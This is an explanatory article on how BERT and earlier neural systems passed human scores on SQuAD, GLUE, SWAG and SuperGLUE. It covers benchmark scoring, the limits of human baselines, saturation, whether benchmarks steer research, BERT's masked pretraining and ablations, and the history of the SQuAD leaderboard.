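# How pretrained language models saturated SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and what this shows about whether benchmarks drive progress

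## The benchmarks and the question they raise

Between 2018 and January 2021, language models passed the published human scores on SQuAD, SWAG, GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are standard tests of English reading and understanding. A language model is a program that learns the patterns of a language from text. The best known of the period is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in October 2018. They trained it first on a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of one task at a time (fine-tuning). In *BERT* (2018), they reported new best results on eleven tasks with this method, using one extra output layer for each task. Other laboratories then built on the method.

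### How a language benchmark worked

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid online crowdworkers to write questions about them and highlight the answers. This first version has 107,785 questions, and every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph, so a computer can mark it. One paragraph describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and falls under gravity. The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct answer is "gravity".

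SQuAD uses two metrics, exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is the same as a human answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system found. If the correct answer is "19 October 1512" and the system answers "October 1512", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match is zero.

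Rajpurkar and his colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. Developers fit a model on the training examples and compare versions of it on the development examples. They never see the test examples, so to get an official score they send the whole model to Stanford, which runs it on the test set and posts the result on a public leaderboard.

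Later benchmarks kept this arrangement with small changes. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines nine existing tasks. In one, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in another, whether a film review is favourable; in several, whether one sentence follows from another. Developers run their system on the unlabelled test data themselves and upload the answers to a website, which averages the nine task scores into one number (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Its successor, SuperGLUE, has eight tasks, most of them new and harder. It limits each user to two submissions a day and six a month, because a team that tries often enough can end up with a system that happens to suit those particular test examples (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

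SWAG (Zellers et al., 2018) is narrower, with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday physical situations, filtered to remove giveaways that existing models could detect. SQuAD 2.0 adds to SQuAD more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, so a system must also abstain when a question has no answer.

| Benchmark | Release | Human score | When a system passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
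| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3 exact match, 91.2 F1 | 3 January 2018 (exact match), 26 September 2018 (F1) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 (published May 2019) | By early July 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.8 exact match, 89.5 F1 | 20 March 2019 (both) |
| SWAG | August 2018 | 85.0 (one expert) | October 2018 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | By January 2021 |

Both SQuAD 1.1 dates fall before BERT's first entry on that leaderboard, on 5 October 2018. The GLUE row is also unusual, because the benchmark had no overall human score for its first year.

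### What a human score means

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people obtained under stated conditions, and it can change considerably when the conditions do. SQuAD has at least three published human F1 scores: the original paper gave 86.8, the version 1.1 leaderboard lists 91.2, and *NewsQA* (Trischler et al., 2016) reported 80.7 using a different method. Systems on the leaderboard first passed 80.7 in January 2017, 86.8 in November 2017 and 91.2 in September 2018, so the date they reached "human level" varies by about twenty months depending on which human score is used.

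The workers whose answers produced the human scores were not aiming for the highest score possible. On SQuAD, they had a suggested pace of 24 seconds per question. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) has an example in which one worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two gave "Scottish Parliament building". The disagreement lowered the human score, though nobody had misread anything. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told Full Fact that the human evaluation checked "the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

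GLUE's human score is similar. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired non-experts, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five people on each test item. They called the result a conservative estimate. On one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat these annotators by more than 12 F1 points. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write brief instructions that matched the labels. Some of BERT's lead probably came from learning how that dataset was labelled.

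On most SuperGLUE tasks, humans and systems were scored on different sets of examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) points out that the human score for the yes/no question task rests on 100 examples, about 3% of the test set, while systems answered all of it. The paper also reports wrong and ambiguous answers in the official key. A model can sometimes reproduce such answers by picking up accidental regularities that the training and test data share, while a careful human reader is marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

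A better argument against equating a high score with mastery comes from SQuAD's creators. By early 2018 systems had passed the human exact match score, but Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) judged in *Know What You Don't Know* that these systems were still far from understanding language. Since every question had an answer in the paragraph, a model only needed to pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question, which is a real skill but a narrower one than reading. When the researchers added unanswerable questions and retrained a strong system on the new mixture, its F1 fell from 85.8 to 66.3, while the human F1 fell from 91.2 to 89.5.

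### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the ceiling or the human baseline that it no longer separates them. This often happens soon after systems pass the human score, but the two events are distinct. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation without human scores, as the point when the top systems are statistically alike and their scores approach the highest level observed. If the top systems are alike but their scores are not near that level, they call this stagnation, since a new type of model may still pull ahead.

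The statistical part is simple enough to try on SQuAD 2.0. Let s₁ and s₅ be the first and fifth best scores, as fractions, and n the number of test questions. The standard error of the gap between them is roughly √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n], and a gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. On 20 March 2019, when a system first passed the human score, the five best exact match scores ran from 87.1 down to 85.2. With 8,862 test questions that is a gap of almost four standard errors, so the benchmark could still tell good systems from slightly less good ones. The five best scores of later years run from 90.9 to 90.7, a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, and the ranking among them means very little. (Akhtar and colleagues use a smaller effective n in their own index, to keep very large test sets from dominating, and would declare saturation sooner.)

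Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study showed saturation, and keeping the test answers private made little difference. This fits the history of GLUE and SuperGLUE, which saturated even though their test answers were private.

### The question

When one pretrained model raises the scores on many benchmarks with hardly any work aimed at each, it is unclear whether the benchmarks contributed to that progress or only measured it. One answer is that better pretraining, more text and more computing power caused the progress, and would have done so even if nobody had published GLUE. Another is that the people who built the general methods were watching the scores as they worked, so the benchmarks influenced the methods even though no model had a part made for them. In 2026 people argue over this because researchers keep publishing benchmarks for abilities that some of those researchers would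 rather AI did not gain quickly. Some fear that such a benchmark gives developers a target and so speeds up AI capabilities, while others think general methods will produce the abilities anyway and the benchmark only makes them visible.

### Four kinds of steering

The idea that benchmarks "drive" progress is vague, so it helps to divide it into kinds of steering, meaning ways a published benchmark changes what developers build. There are at least four kinds, and they affect scores differently.

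The crudest kind is test-specific engineering, where a developer builds an architecture, a rule or a dataset to raise the score on one benchmark. About half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so several teams added a component that helps the system decide when to abstain. They called it an "answer verifier", and the word "verifier" recurs in system names throughout Stanford's leaderboard. A verifier can raise the score on SQuAD 2.0, but it is no use on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, or on a test of grammar. Work of this kind should therefore produce a gain on one benchmark and little or none on the others. SuperGLUE favored tasks with simple inputs and outputs so that developers would have little reason to build an elaborate model for a single task.

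Task training, in which a developer fits a model to the training examples supplied with a benchmark, is less obvious because it was standard practice in this period. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per GLUE task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. On the task with the largest training set, 393,000 sentence pairs, accuracy dropped from about 87% to about 62%. Gains that depend on task training should shrink in this way when researchers withhold examples, and also when the test data differ in kind from the training data. But if ten benchmarks each come with a training set, one model can improve on all ten, with part of each gain coming from that benchmark's own training examples. A broad rise in scores is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it looks.

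In method selection, developers keep or drop general methods according to their benchmark scores. A team might pretrain two models, one that reads only from left to right and one that uses the words on both sides, fine-tune both on GLUE, and keep the one with the higher average score. The chosen method isn't specific to GLUE, so if the choice was a good one, scores should rise on many benchmarks together, including some the team never looked at.

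We would see the same thing if the benchmarks had no influence and a better way of pretraining had simply come along. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how developers made their choices and what they would have done without the benchmarks, which score tables don't show. There is some reason to take selection seriously. GLUE's designers included tasks with little training data to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another. A year later, in the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues described GLUE as "a testbed and showcase" for the developers of BERT and of GPT, an earlier pretrained model from OpenAI. But developers may have used GLUE to showcase models they would have built anyway.

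In the last kind, attention and investment, a benchmark draws researchers, prestige or money to a capability. In January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on SQuAD's exact match measure, against 82.304 for the human baseline. That 0.14-point margin prompted a Bloomberg story, which Fortune ran as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Headlines like that give a company a reason to put more people on reading comprehension. The effect would likely be slow and broad. More teams would work on the capability, scores would rise on other tests of it, and it would improve faster than capabilities without a famous leaderboard.

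Differences between fields are still hard to interpret. Declerck and colleagues found in 2023 that the best systems outscored humans on SQuAD and on most SuperGLUE tasks but trailed them by 8 points on XTREME, a benchmark that covers dozens of languages. That gap could be due to less attention to languages other than English, or to the scarcity of pretraining text in many of them.

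## BERT: one pretrained model tested on eleven tasks

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. A transformer is a kind of neural network that researchers at Google developed in 2017. Its encoder is the half that converts each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Devlin and colleagues kept the encoder almost unchanged but introduced a new way to pretrain it.

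### ELMo and GPT

Pretraining on unlabelled text was already working well before BERT. For a model known as ELMo, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two language models on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and one to predict the previous word. They then froze both models and fed the output into existing systems for particular tasks. For word k, the extra input is

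γ Σⱼ sⱼ hₖⱼ

where hₖⱼ is the vector that layer j produces for that word. Training on the task sets the weights sⱼ, which add up to one, and the scaling factor γ.

ELMo improved on the best earlier result in all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. On coreference (working out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing), the average F1 rose from 67.2 to 70.4. But each task still needed its own system design. For example, the coreference system ranked and clustered phrases, while the system for finding names ended in a layer that checks whether neighbouring labels fit together.

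OpenAI's GPT did away with most of this in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books by having it predict each word from the words before it. They then added one output layer for each task and continued training the whole network on the labelled examples, rather than freezing it. They handled differences in task format by rearranging the input, without changing the network. For example, to answer a multiple-choice question about a passage, they ran the passage and question through the model once with each answer and compared the scores. GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, including some results from ensembles, which combine the answers of several models.

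### Pretraining with hidden words

GPT reads from left to right, so in the sentence "I accessed the bank account" it has to represent "bank" using only "I accessed the", without the word "account", which settles the meaning. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) uses this example to explain why BERT draws on the words on both sides. In a model that does this, however, a word can leak into its own prediction. The first layer mixes information about "bank" into the vector for "account", the second layer can read it back from there when predicting "bank", and the network learns little more than copying.

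BERT avoids this with masked language modelling, in which the network predicts words missing from its input. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats left-to-right prediction as a special case of this, where the mask covers everything to the right of the target.

Devlin and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose the program that prepares the training data replaces "hairy" with a special blank symbol. The network starts with one vector per position, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token (a word or a piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 30,000), one for its place in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input. In each layer, every position receives a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, and the weights depend on how well those vectors match. The blank's starting vector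 contains nothing about "hairy", but the first layer adds information about "dog" and "is", and later layers refine it. After the last layer, the network turns the blank's vector into a score for each of the 30,000 tokens, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

If "hairy" gets a probability of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and if the probability later reaches 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The loss will not reach zero, because "friendly" would also have been a sensible guess. To predict billions of words well, the network has to learn grammar, common facts and how the words in a sentence relate to one another.

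The program picks 15% of the tokens at random, or about 77 in a sequence of 512. It replaces 80% of these with the blank and 10% with random tokens, so that the sentence might become "my dog is apple", and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The network has to predict the original token in every case. The program doesn't blank all the chosen tokens because blanks never appear in the real tasks. Since any word in the input might be wrong, the network has to keep a useful vector for every position, not only for the blanks.

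Neither the 15% nor the 80/10/10 rule turned out to be essential. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that networks the size of the larger BERT did better with 40% masking, which raised F1 on SQuAD from 88.0 to 89.8. With 80% masking, F1 was still 86.2. They also found that using the blank every time worked slightly better on most tasks than the 80/10/10 rule. Devlin and colleagues had seen almost no difference between the two when they fine-tuned the whole network, though the mixture helped when they froze it.

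BERT also has a second pretraining task, next sentence prediction. Each input contains two passages, and the network has to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text. Half the time it did, and half the time it comes from a random place in the collection. For example, "The man went to the store" might be paired with "he bought a gallon of milk" or with "penguins are flightless birds". The finished model is right 97% to 98% of the time. Devlin and colleagues added the task because question answering and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another) depend on how two passages relate, which predicting single words does not directly teach.

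BERT was trained on unlabeled text from BooksCorpus, with 800 million words, and English Wikipedia, with 2.5 billion. It went through these 3.3 billion words about 40 times. Devlin and colleagues built two models. BERT-Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They matched its size to GPT's so the two could be compared. BERT-Large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each took four days to pretrain, on 16 of Google's TPU chips for Base and 64 for Large. Devlin and Chang credited much of their success to the chips, which let them experiment quickly and so move beyond existing methods.

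### Fine-tuning with one small layer

Every input to BERT begins with a special marker that stands for no word. For a task in which the system chooses a label, fine-tuning uses the marker's final vector, C. This has H numbers, or 1,024 in BERT-Large. If there are K possible labels, the developer adds a grid of new weights W with K rows and H columns. The product CWᵀ gives one score per label, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training maximises

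log softmax(CWᵀ)

for the correct label.

An entailment task usually has three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the scores for a pair are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If "follows" is correct, its log probability is about −0.41, and training moves it towards zero. The new layer has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights, but fine-tuning also changes the other 340 million.

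Other tasks need slightly different additions. A SQuAD answer is a stretch of the paragraph, so the new parts are two vectors, S and E. The model multiplies each token's final vector by S to score it as the start of the answer and by E to score it as the end, then picks the highest-scoring pair in which the end does not come before the start. For SQuAD 2.0, the opening marker also serves as the "no answer" option, with a threshold that the developers set on the development data. For SWAG, the developers run each of the four possible endings through the network and score it with one new vector.

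Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. According to Devlin and Chang, anyone could train a state-of-the-art question answering system from the released model in about 30 minutes on one cloud TPU, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

### The eleven results

The first eight tasks in the table belong to GLUE. Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the table gives another measure. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation between the system's labels and the true ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

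| Task | What the system decides | Labelled training examples | Best earlier score | BERT-Large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 393,000 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| QQP | Whether two Quora questions mean the same (F1) | 364,000 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 1.8 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | 87.4 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
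| SST-2 | Whether a film review is favourable | 67,000 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical (Matthews correlation) | 8,500 | 45.4 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are (correlation) | 5,700 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 5.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same (F1) | 3,500 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 3.3 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 8.4 |
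| SQuAD 1.1 | Which words in a paragraph answer a question (F1) | 88,000 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, or that there is no answer (F1) | 130,000 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 5.1 |
| SWAG | Which of four endings is most plausible | 73,000 | 59.2 | 86.3 | 27.1 |

BERT-Large averages 82.1 over eight GLUE tasks, and GPT averages 75.1. These averages count MNLI's two test sets separately and leave out the ninth task, WNLI, on which every trained system had done worse than always giving the most common answer. The figures are from the May 2019 revision of the paper. The October 2018 version gave averages of 81.9 and 75.2 because its QNLI scores were different, at 91.1 for BERT and 88.1 for GPT.

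No earlier system had led on all of these tasks. GPT trailed older systems on SST-2, MRPC and RTE, and the best earlier score on MRPC came from a 2013 method. BERT beat all of these systems with one design, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that the method is general.

The size of some gains depends on which scores are compared. SWAG was two months old, and BERT's 27.1-point gain is over its creators' own baseline, which scored 59.2. The revised paper also lists GPT at 78.0, which would cut the gain to 8.3 points. On STS-B, Radford and colleagues reported 82.0 for GPT, which would make the gain 4.5 points. The 93.2 on SQuAD 1.1 comes from an ensemble of seven BERT models that had also trained on TriviaQA, another question answering dataset. A single model with the same extra data scored 91.8, about level with the best earlier ensemble.

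The tasks also overlap. GLUE's QNLI task reuses questions from SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 extends SQuAD 1.1, and three other GLUE tasks involve judging whether two sentences mean the same or nearly the same. A method that is good at comparing two pieces of text should do well on most of them, so eleven records are weaker evidence than records on eleven unrelated tasks would be.

BERT did not set a record on a twelfth test, CoNLL-2003, in which a system labels the names of people, places and organisations in news text. BERT-Large scored an F1 of 92.8, while the best earlier system had scored 93.1. In October 2018, Devlin and colleagues had compared their score with an earlier result of 92.6 and counted this task among the eleven records. The revised paper uses the 93.1 figure, and SQuAD 2.0 replaces CoNLL-2003 among the eleven.

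### Where the gains came from

BERT-Base, which is the same size as GPT, averages 79.6 on the eight GLUE tasks. So about 4.5 points of BERT-Large's 7-point lead over GPT came without a bigger network, and the other 2.5 came from the increase in size.

Devlin and colleagues also pretrained smaller models to study the effect of size further. Accuracy on MNLI's development examples was 77.9% with 3 layers, 81.9% with 6, 84.4% with 12 and 86.6% with 24, although the 24-layer network also had longer vectors. More surprisingly, accuracy also rose on MRPC, from 79.8% to 87.8%, even though it has only about 3,500 labelled training examples. A large network trained on so little data would normally memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. Pretraining apparently removed much of that problem, so larger models helped even on tasks with few labelled examples.

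They also removed parts of the pretraining from BERT-Base, one after another, in what researchers call an ablation. The scores are again on development examples:

| Version of BERT-Base | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right only, without next sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

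Removing next sentence prediction lowered BERT's score by 3.5 points on QNLI and by less than one point elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues concluded that the exercise mattered, but Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the pretraining on the same text and found that results without it were as good or slightly better. MNLI accuracy rose from 84.0 to 84.7 and F1 on SQuAD 1.1 from 90.4 to 90.6. They suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the exercise but kept feeding the network pairs of separate passages, from which it learns less than from continuous text. Next sentence prediction probably contributed little to BERT's records.

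Reading in both directions mattered more, though the effect varied by task. Without it, F1 on SQuAD fell by another 10 points and accuracy on MRPC by 9, but accuracy on SST-2 fell by only half a point. The SQuAD score dropped partly because a left-to-right model has to judge whether a word starts the answer without using the words that follow. When Devlin and colleagues put a small two-way network on top of the left-to-right model, F1 on SQuAD recovered to 84.9, still 3 points below the masked model.

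The left-to-right version may also have been a weak baseline. It was trained on four times as much text as GPT, yet it got the same 82.1 on MNLI and a lower score on QNLI (though GPT's scores are on the test examples). The extra text may not have helped much, or Radford and colleagues may have tuned their model better. If they did tune it better, the table exaggerates the benefit of reading in both directions.

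Larger experiments have since partly supported BERT's central claim. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) pretrained 38 models of up to a billion parameters on the same sequence of text. They let every model read in both directions during fine-tuning, even those pretrained left-to-right, so their comparison isolates the effect of pretraining better than BERT's did. Masked pretraining was generally better, with its largest lead on question answering. But left-to-right pretraining did as well or better on labelling names, the kind of task on which BERT did not set a record. It also did better early in training, whereas Devlin and colleagues had found that the masked model took the lead almost immediately. For a fixed amount of computing, left-to-right training followed by masked training beat masked training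 alone.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compares pairs of encoders and left-to-right models with matched training, also finds that encoders do better on classification. An encoder with 400 million parameters scores 91.3 on MNLI, compared with 89.9 for a left-to-right model with a billion.

None of BERT's ablations removes pretraining entirely, so they don't measure its total contribution. Radford and colleagues did remove it from GPT. When they trained the same transformer on the labelled examples alone, its average over eight GLUE tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Keeping the pretraining but replacing the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network, lowered the average by only 5.6 points. Without pretraining, the score fell by 51 points on STS-B but only 6 on MNLI, which has far more labelled examples. It fell by only 2 points on RTE, the smallest of the eight tasks, but there GPT was barely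 better than guessing even with pretraining.

The effect is larger for a network the size of BERT-Large. Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned one from random starting weights and got an F1 of 10.8 on SQuAD, against 88.0 with pretraining. Systems with specialised architectures could already do well on SQuAD without a pretrained language model. The one to which Peters and colleagues added ELMo had an F1 of 81.1 beforehand, thanks to an architecture designed for reading comprehension. Pretraining let a plain network outperform a specialised one.

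Most of BERT's advantage therefore seems to come from general pretraining, a larger network and the use of context on both sides of each word. None of these is specific to one benchmark, though ablations can't show whether benchmark scores influenced the decision to use them.

### One pretrained network, eleven fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, so Devlin and colleagues ended up with a separate model for each of the eleven tasks. The model that classifies film reviews cannot answer SQuAD questions. BERT made most task-specific architectures unnecessary, but each model still had to be trained on its own benchmark's labelled examples, between 2,500 and 393,000 of them.

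BERT also still needed a little tuning for each task. On every GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, and kept the one that did best on the development examples. Fine-tuning BERT-Large on small datasets sometimes failed, so they ran it several times and kept the best run. But they submitted each size of BERT only once to the GLUE server and made only one submission to SQuAD 1.1, so adaptive overfitting to the hidden test answers can't explain those results.

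It is harder to say how much each copy learned from its labels and how much from pretraining. On CoNLL-2003, Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-Base and trained only a small network on top of it. This scored an F1 of 96.1 on development examples, compared with 96.4 when they fine-tuned the whole model. For this task, the pretrained vectors already held nearly all the useful information, though training the small network to use it still took about 200,000 labelled words.

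Radford and colleagues also tried GPT on some tasks without any labelled examples. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining, so the model was learning something about these tasks before it saw any labels.

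## SQuAD: most of the gain came before BERT

Between June 2016 and September 2018, before BERT, the best F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 51.0 to 91.7, passing the human score of 91.2. BERT's ensemble then reached 93.2, so 96% of the total gain came before BERT, though some of the earlier systems also had pretrained parts. On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, about half of the rise to the human score came from BERT and additions to it.

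### Writing and scoring the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew their articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure based on links between pages. They dropped paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, leaving 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, paid $9 an hour, had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. The web form displayed a reminder to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting, since a question that repeats the paragraph's wording is easy to answer by matching words.

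Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each development and test question. The scoring program compares a system's answer with each reference answer and keeps the highest score. It ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and its F1 score does not depend on word order.

One question asks for the articles of a regulation on workers' free movement that contain its main rules on equal treatment. The reference answer is "articles 1 to 7", and a system called BiDAF answered "1 to 7". The two strings differ, so exact match is 0. Precision is 1 and recall is 3/4, so

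F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.86.

If another worker had highlighted just "1 to 7", both scores would be 1. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all questions, times 100.

Near misses like this are common. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced BiDAF, reports a check of 50 answers that had failed exact match. Half were wrong only in where they started or ended.

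Most of the questions can be answered from a single sentence of the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 of them by hand and found that 64% differ in sentence structure from the passage that answers them, but only 14% require combining several sentences. A system can therefore answer many of the questions by finding the sentence that best matches the question and extracting the right phrase from it. Researchers spent the next two years building networks to do this.

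### From 51.0 to 91.7

The first baseline was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted clues. It had 180 million possible clues, such as the word "fall" in the question together with "gravity" as the answer. It picked the right sentence 79% of the time but often the wrong phrase within it. It also memorised a lot of its training data, scoring an F1 of 91.7 on the training questions and 51.0 on new ones.

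Neural networks quickly improved on this. By 27 August 2016, a system from Singapore Management University had raised F1 to 70.7, almost half of the eventual gain. The table shows some of the main steps, mostly from Stanford's leaderboard.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 | Known pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 | No word vectors |
| November 2016 | BiDAF, single model | 68.0 | 77.3 | Fixed word vectors |
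| October 2017 | QANet, single model | 76.2 | 84.6 | Fixed word vectors |
| November 2017 | BiDAF + self-attention + ELMo, ensemble | 81.0 | 87.4 | ELMo |
| January 2018 | R-Net+, ensemble | 82.7 | 88.5 | Unknown |
| July 2018 | QANet, ensemble | 84.5 | 90.5 | Unknown for this version |
| September 2018 | nlnet, ensemble | 86.0 | 91.7 | Unknown |
| October 2018 | BERT, ensemble | 87.4 | 93.2 | Whole network |
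| | Human score | 82.3 | 91.2 | |

Most reading systems of the time, such as BiDAF, used one network to encode the question and the paragraph and another to match them. BERT uses the same transformer layers for both, as Bao, Dong and colleagues point out.

BiDAF first gives each word in the question and paragraph a fixed vector from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors computed from a large body of text. It adds a second vector built from the word's letters, which helps with rare words. LSTM networks then process the question and the paragraph in both directions and adjust each word's vector to reflect the words around it. Before this step, the words closest to "when" include "after" and "before", but afterwards they include years such as 1945 and 1991.

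Call the adjusted vectors hₜ for paragraph word t and uⱼ for question word j. BiDAF scores every pair of words:

Sₜⱼ = w · [hₜ; uⱼ; hₜ ∘ uⱼ]

The brackets join three vectors end to end, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and w is a list of weights that the network learns. For each paragraph word, softmax turns the scores into weights aₜⱼ that add up to one, and BiDAF uses them to mix the question vectors:

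ũₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ uⱼ

If "gravity" scores 2 with "what", 2 with "causes" and 0 with "fall", and we ignore the other words, the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The vector that the network attaches to "gravity" therefore comes mostly from "what" and "causes". The network summarizes the question separately for each paragraph word.

BiDAF also looks in the opposite direction, for the paragraph words that matter most to the question. It takes each paragraph word's highest score with any question word, turns these into weights, and adds up the paragraph vectors into a single vector h̃. It then joins everything it knows about word t:

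gₜ = [hₜ; ũₜ; hₜ ∘ ũₜ; hₜ ∘ h̃]

Two more LSTM layers process this sequence. The output layer then gives each word one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. BiDAF picks the start and end whose probabilities have the highest product, among pairs where the end does not come before the start.

The network depended heavily on the matching step. When Seo and colleagues replaced the question summaries ũₜ with a plain average of the question vectors, F1 on the development questions fell from 77.3 to 67.7. Removing only h̃ lowered it to 73.7. The full network has just 2.6 million parameters, less than 1% of BERT-Large's, and trained in about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

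Later systems kept the general plan and changed parts of it. *Gated Self-Matching Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced R-Net, which also matched the paragraph against itself so that the vector for a possible answer could draw on evidence elsewhere in the paragraph. An R-Net ensemble reached 75.9 exact match, the best on the leaderboard at the time.

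*QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the LSTMs with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, and self-attention, which connects distant ones. This network can process all the words at once, and it trained 3 to 13 times faster than versions with LSTMs. The researchers used the extra speed to train on more data. They had a program translate SQuAD's paragraphs into French or German and back, kept the questions unchanged, and used the words spelled most like the old answer as the new one. This sometimes changed the answer slightly, as when "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became "Department of Preparatory Studies". Even so, with the best ratio of original to translated text the team found, the extra paragraphs raised F1 on development questions from 82.7 to 83.8.

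The last leader before BERT was nlnet, from Microsoft Research Asia. Its ensemble scored an F1 of 91.20 on 9 September 2018, 0.02 points below the human score, and 91.68 on 26 September. Devlin and colleagues noted that the top systems on the leaderboard had no up-to-date public descriptions, so it is hard to know what produced those last few points.

### How much of the gain came before BERT

The share of the F1 gain that came before BERT is

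(91.7 − 51.0) / (93.2 − 51.0) = 40.7 / 42.2 ≈ 96%.

The figure is 97% by exact match. The 51.0 comes from version 1.0 of the dataset, but Rajpurkar and colleagues report that an early neural system scored about the same on both versions.

The figure depends partly on the weak starting point, but 91% of the improvement still came before BERT when counted from BiDAF's 77.3. Points also get harder to gain as a score nears 100, and BERT removed about 18% of the F1 error that nlnet had left. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error counts the same, 90% of the improvement came before BERT.

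Some systems before BERT also used pretraining. Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an improved version of BiDAF and raised its F1 from 81.1 to 85.8, and an ensemble of 11 such models took first place on 17 November 2017 with 87.4. CoVe, which takes its word vectors from a pretrained translation system, had already added 1.8 points to a different model. A few more cases are identifiable from names on the leaderboard. A Tel Aviv University system scored 83.3 in August 2017 and 84.2 that December with "LM", for language model, added to its name. A team from Microsoft and China's National University of Defense Technology also entered a system with ELMo in February 2018. R-Net+, nlnet and the later versions of QANet could have used something similar, but their names don't show it.

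The October 2017 version of QANet allows a more cautious estimate because Yu and colleagues describe it in full. Its only pretrained component was GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The translation models that generated its extra training text had been trained on millions of sentence pairs, but they were not part of the network. QANet's test F1 of 84.6 accounts for 33.6 of the 42.2 points gained, or about 80%. Another 17% came between that result and nlnet's, some of it probably from pretrained language models. BERT's lead over nlnet makes up the last 3.5%.

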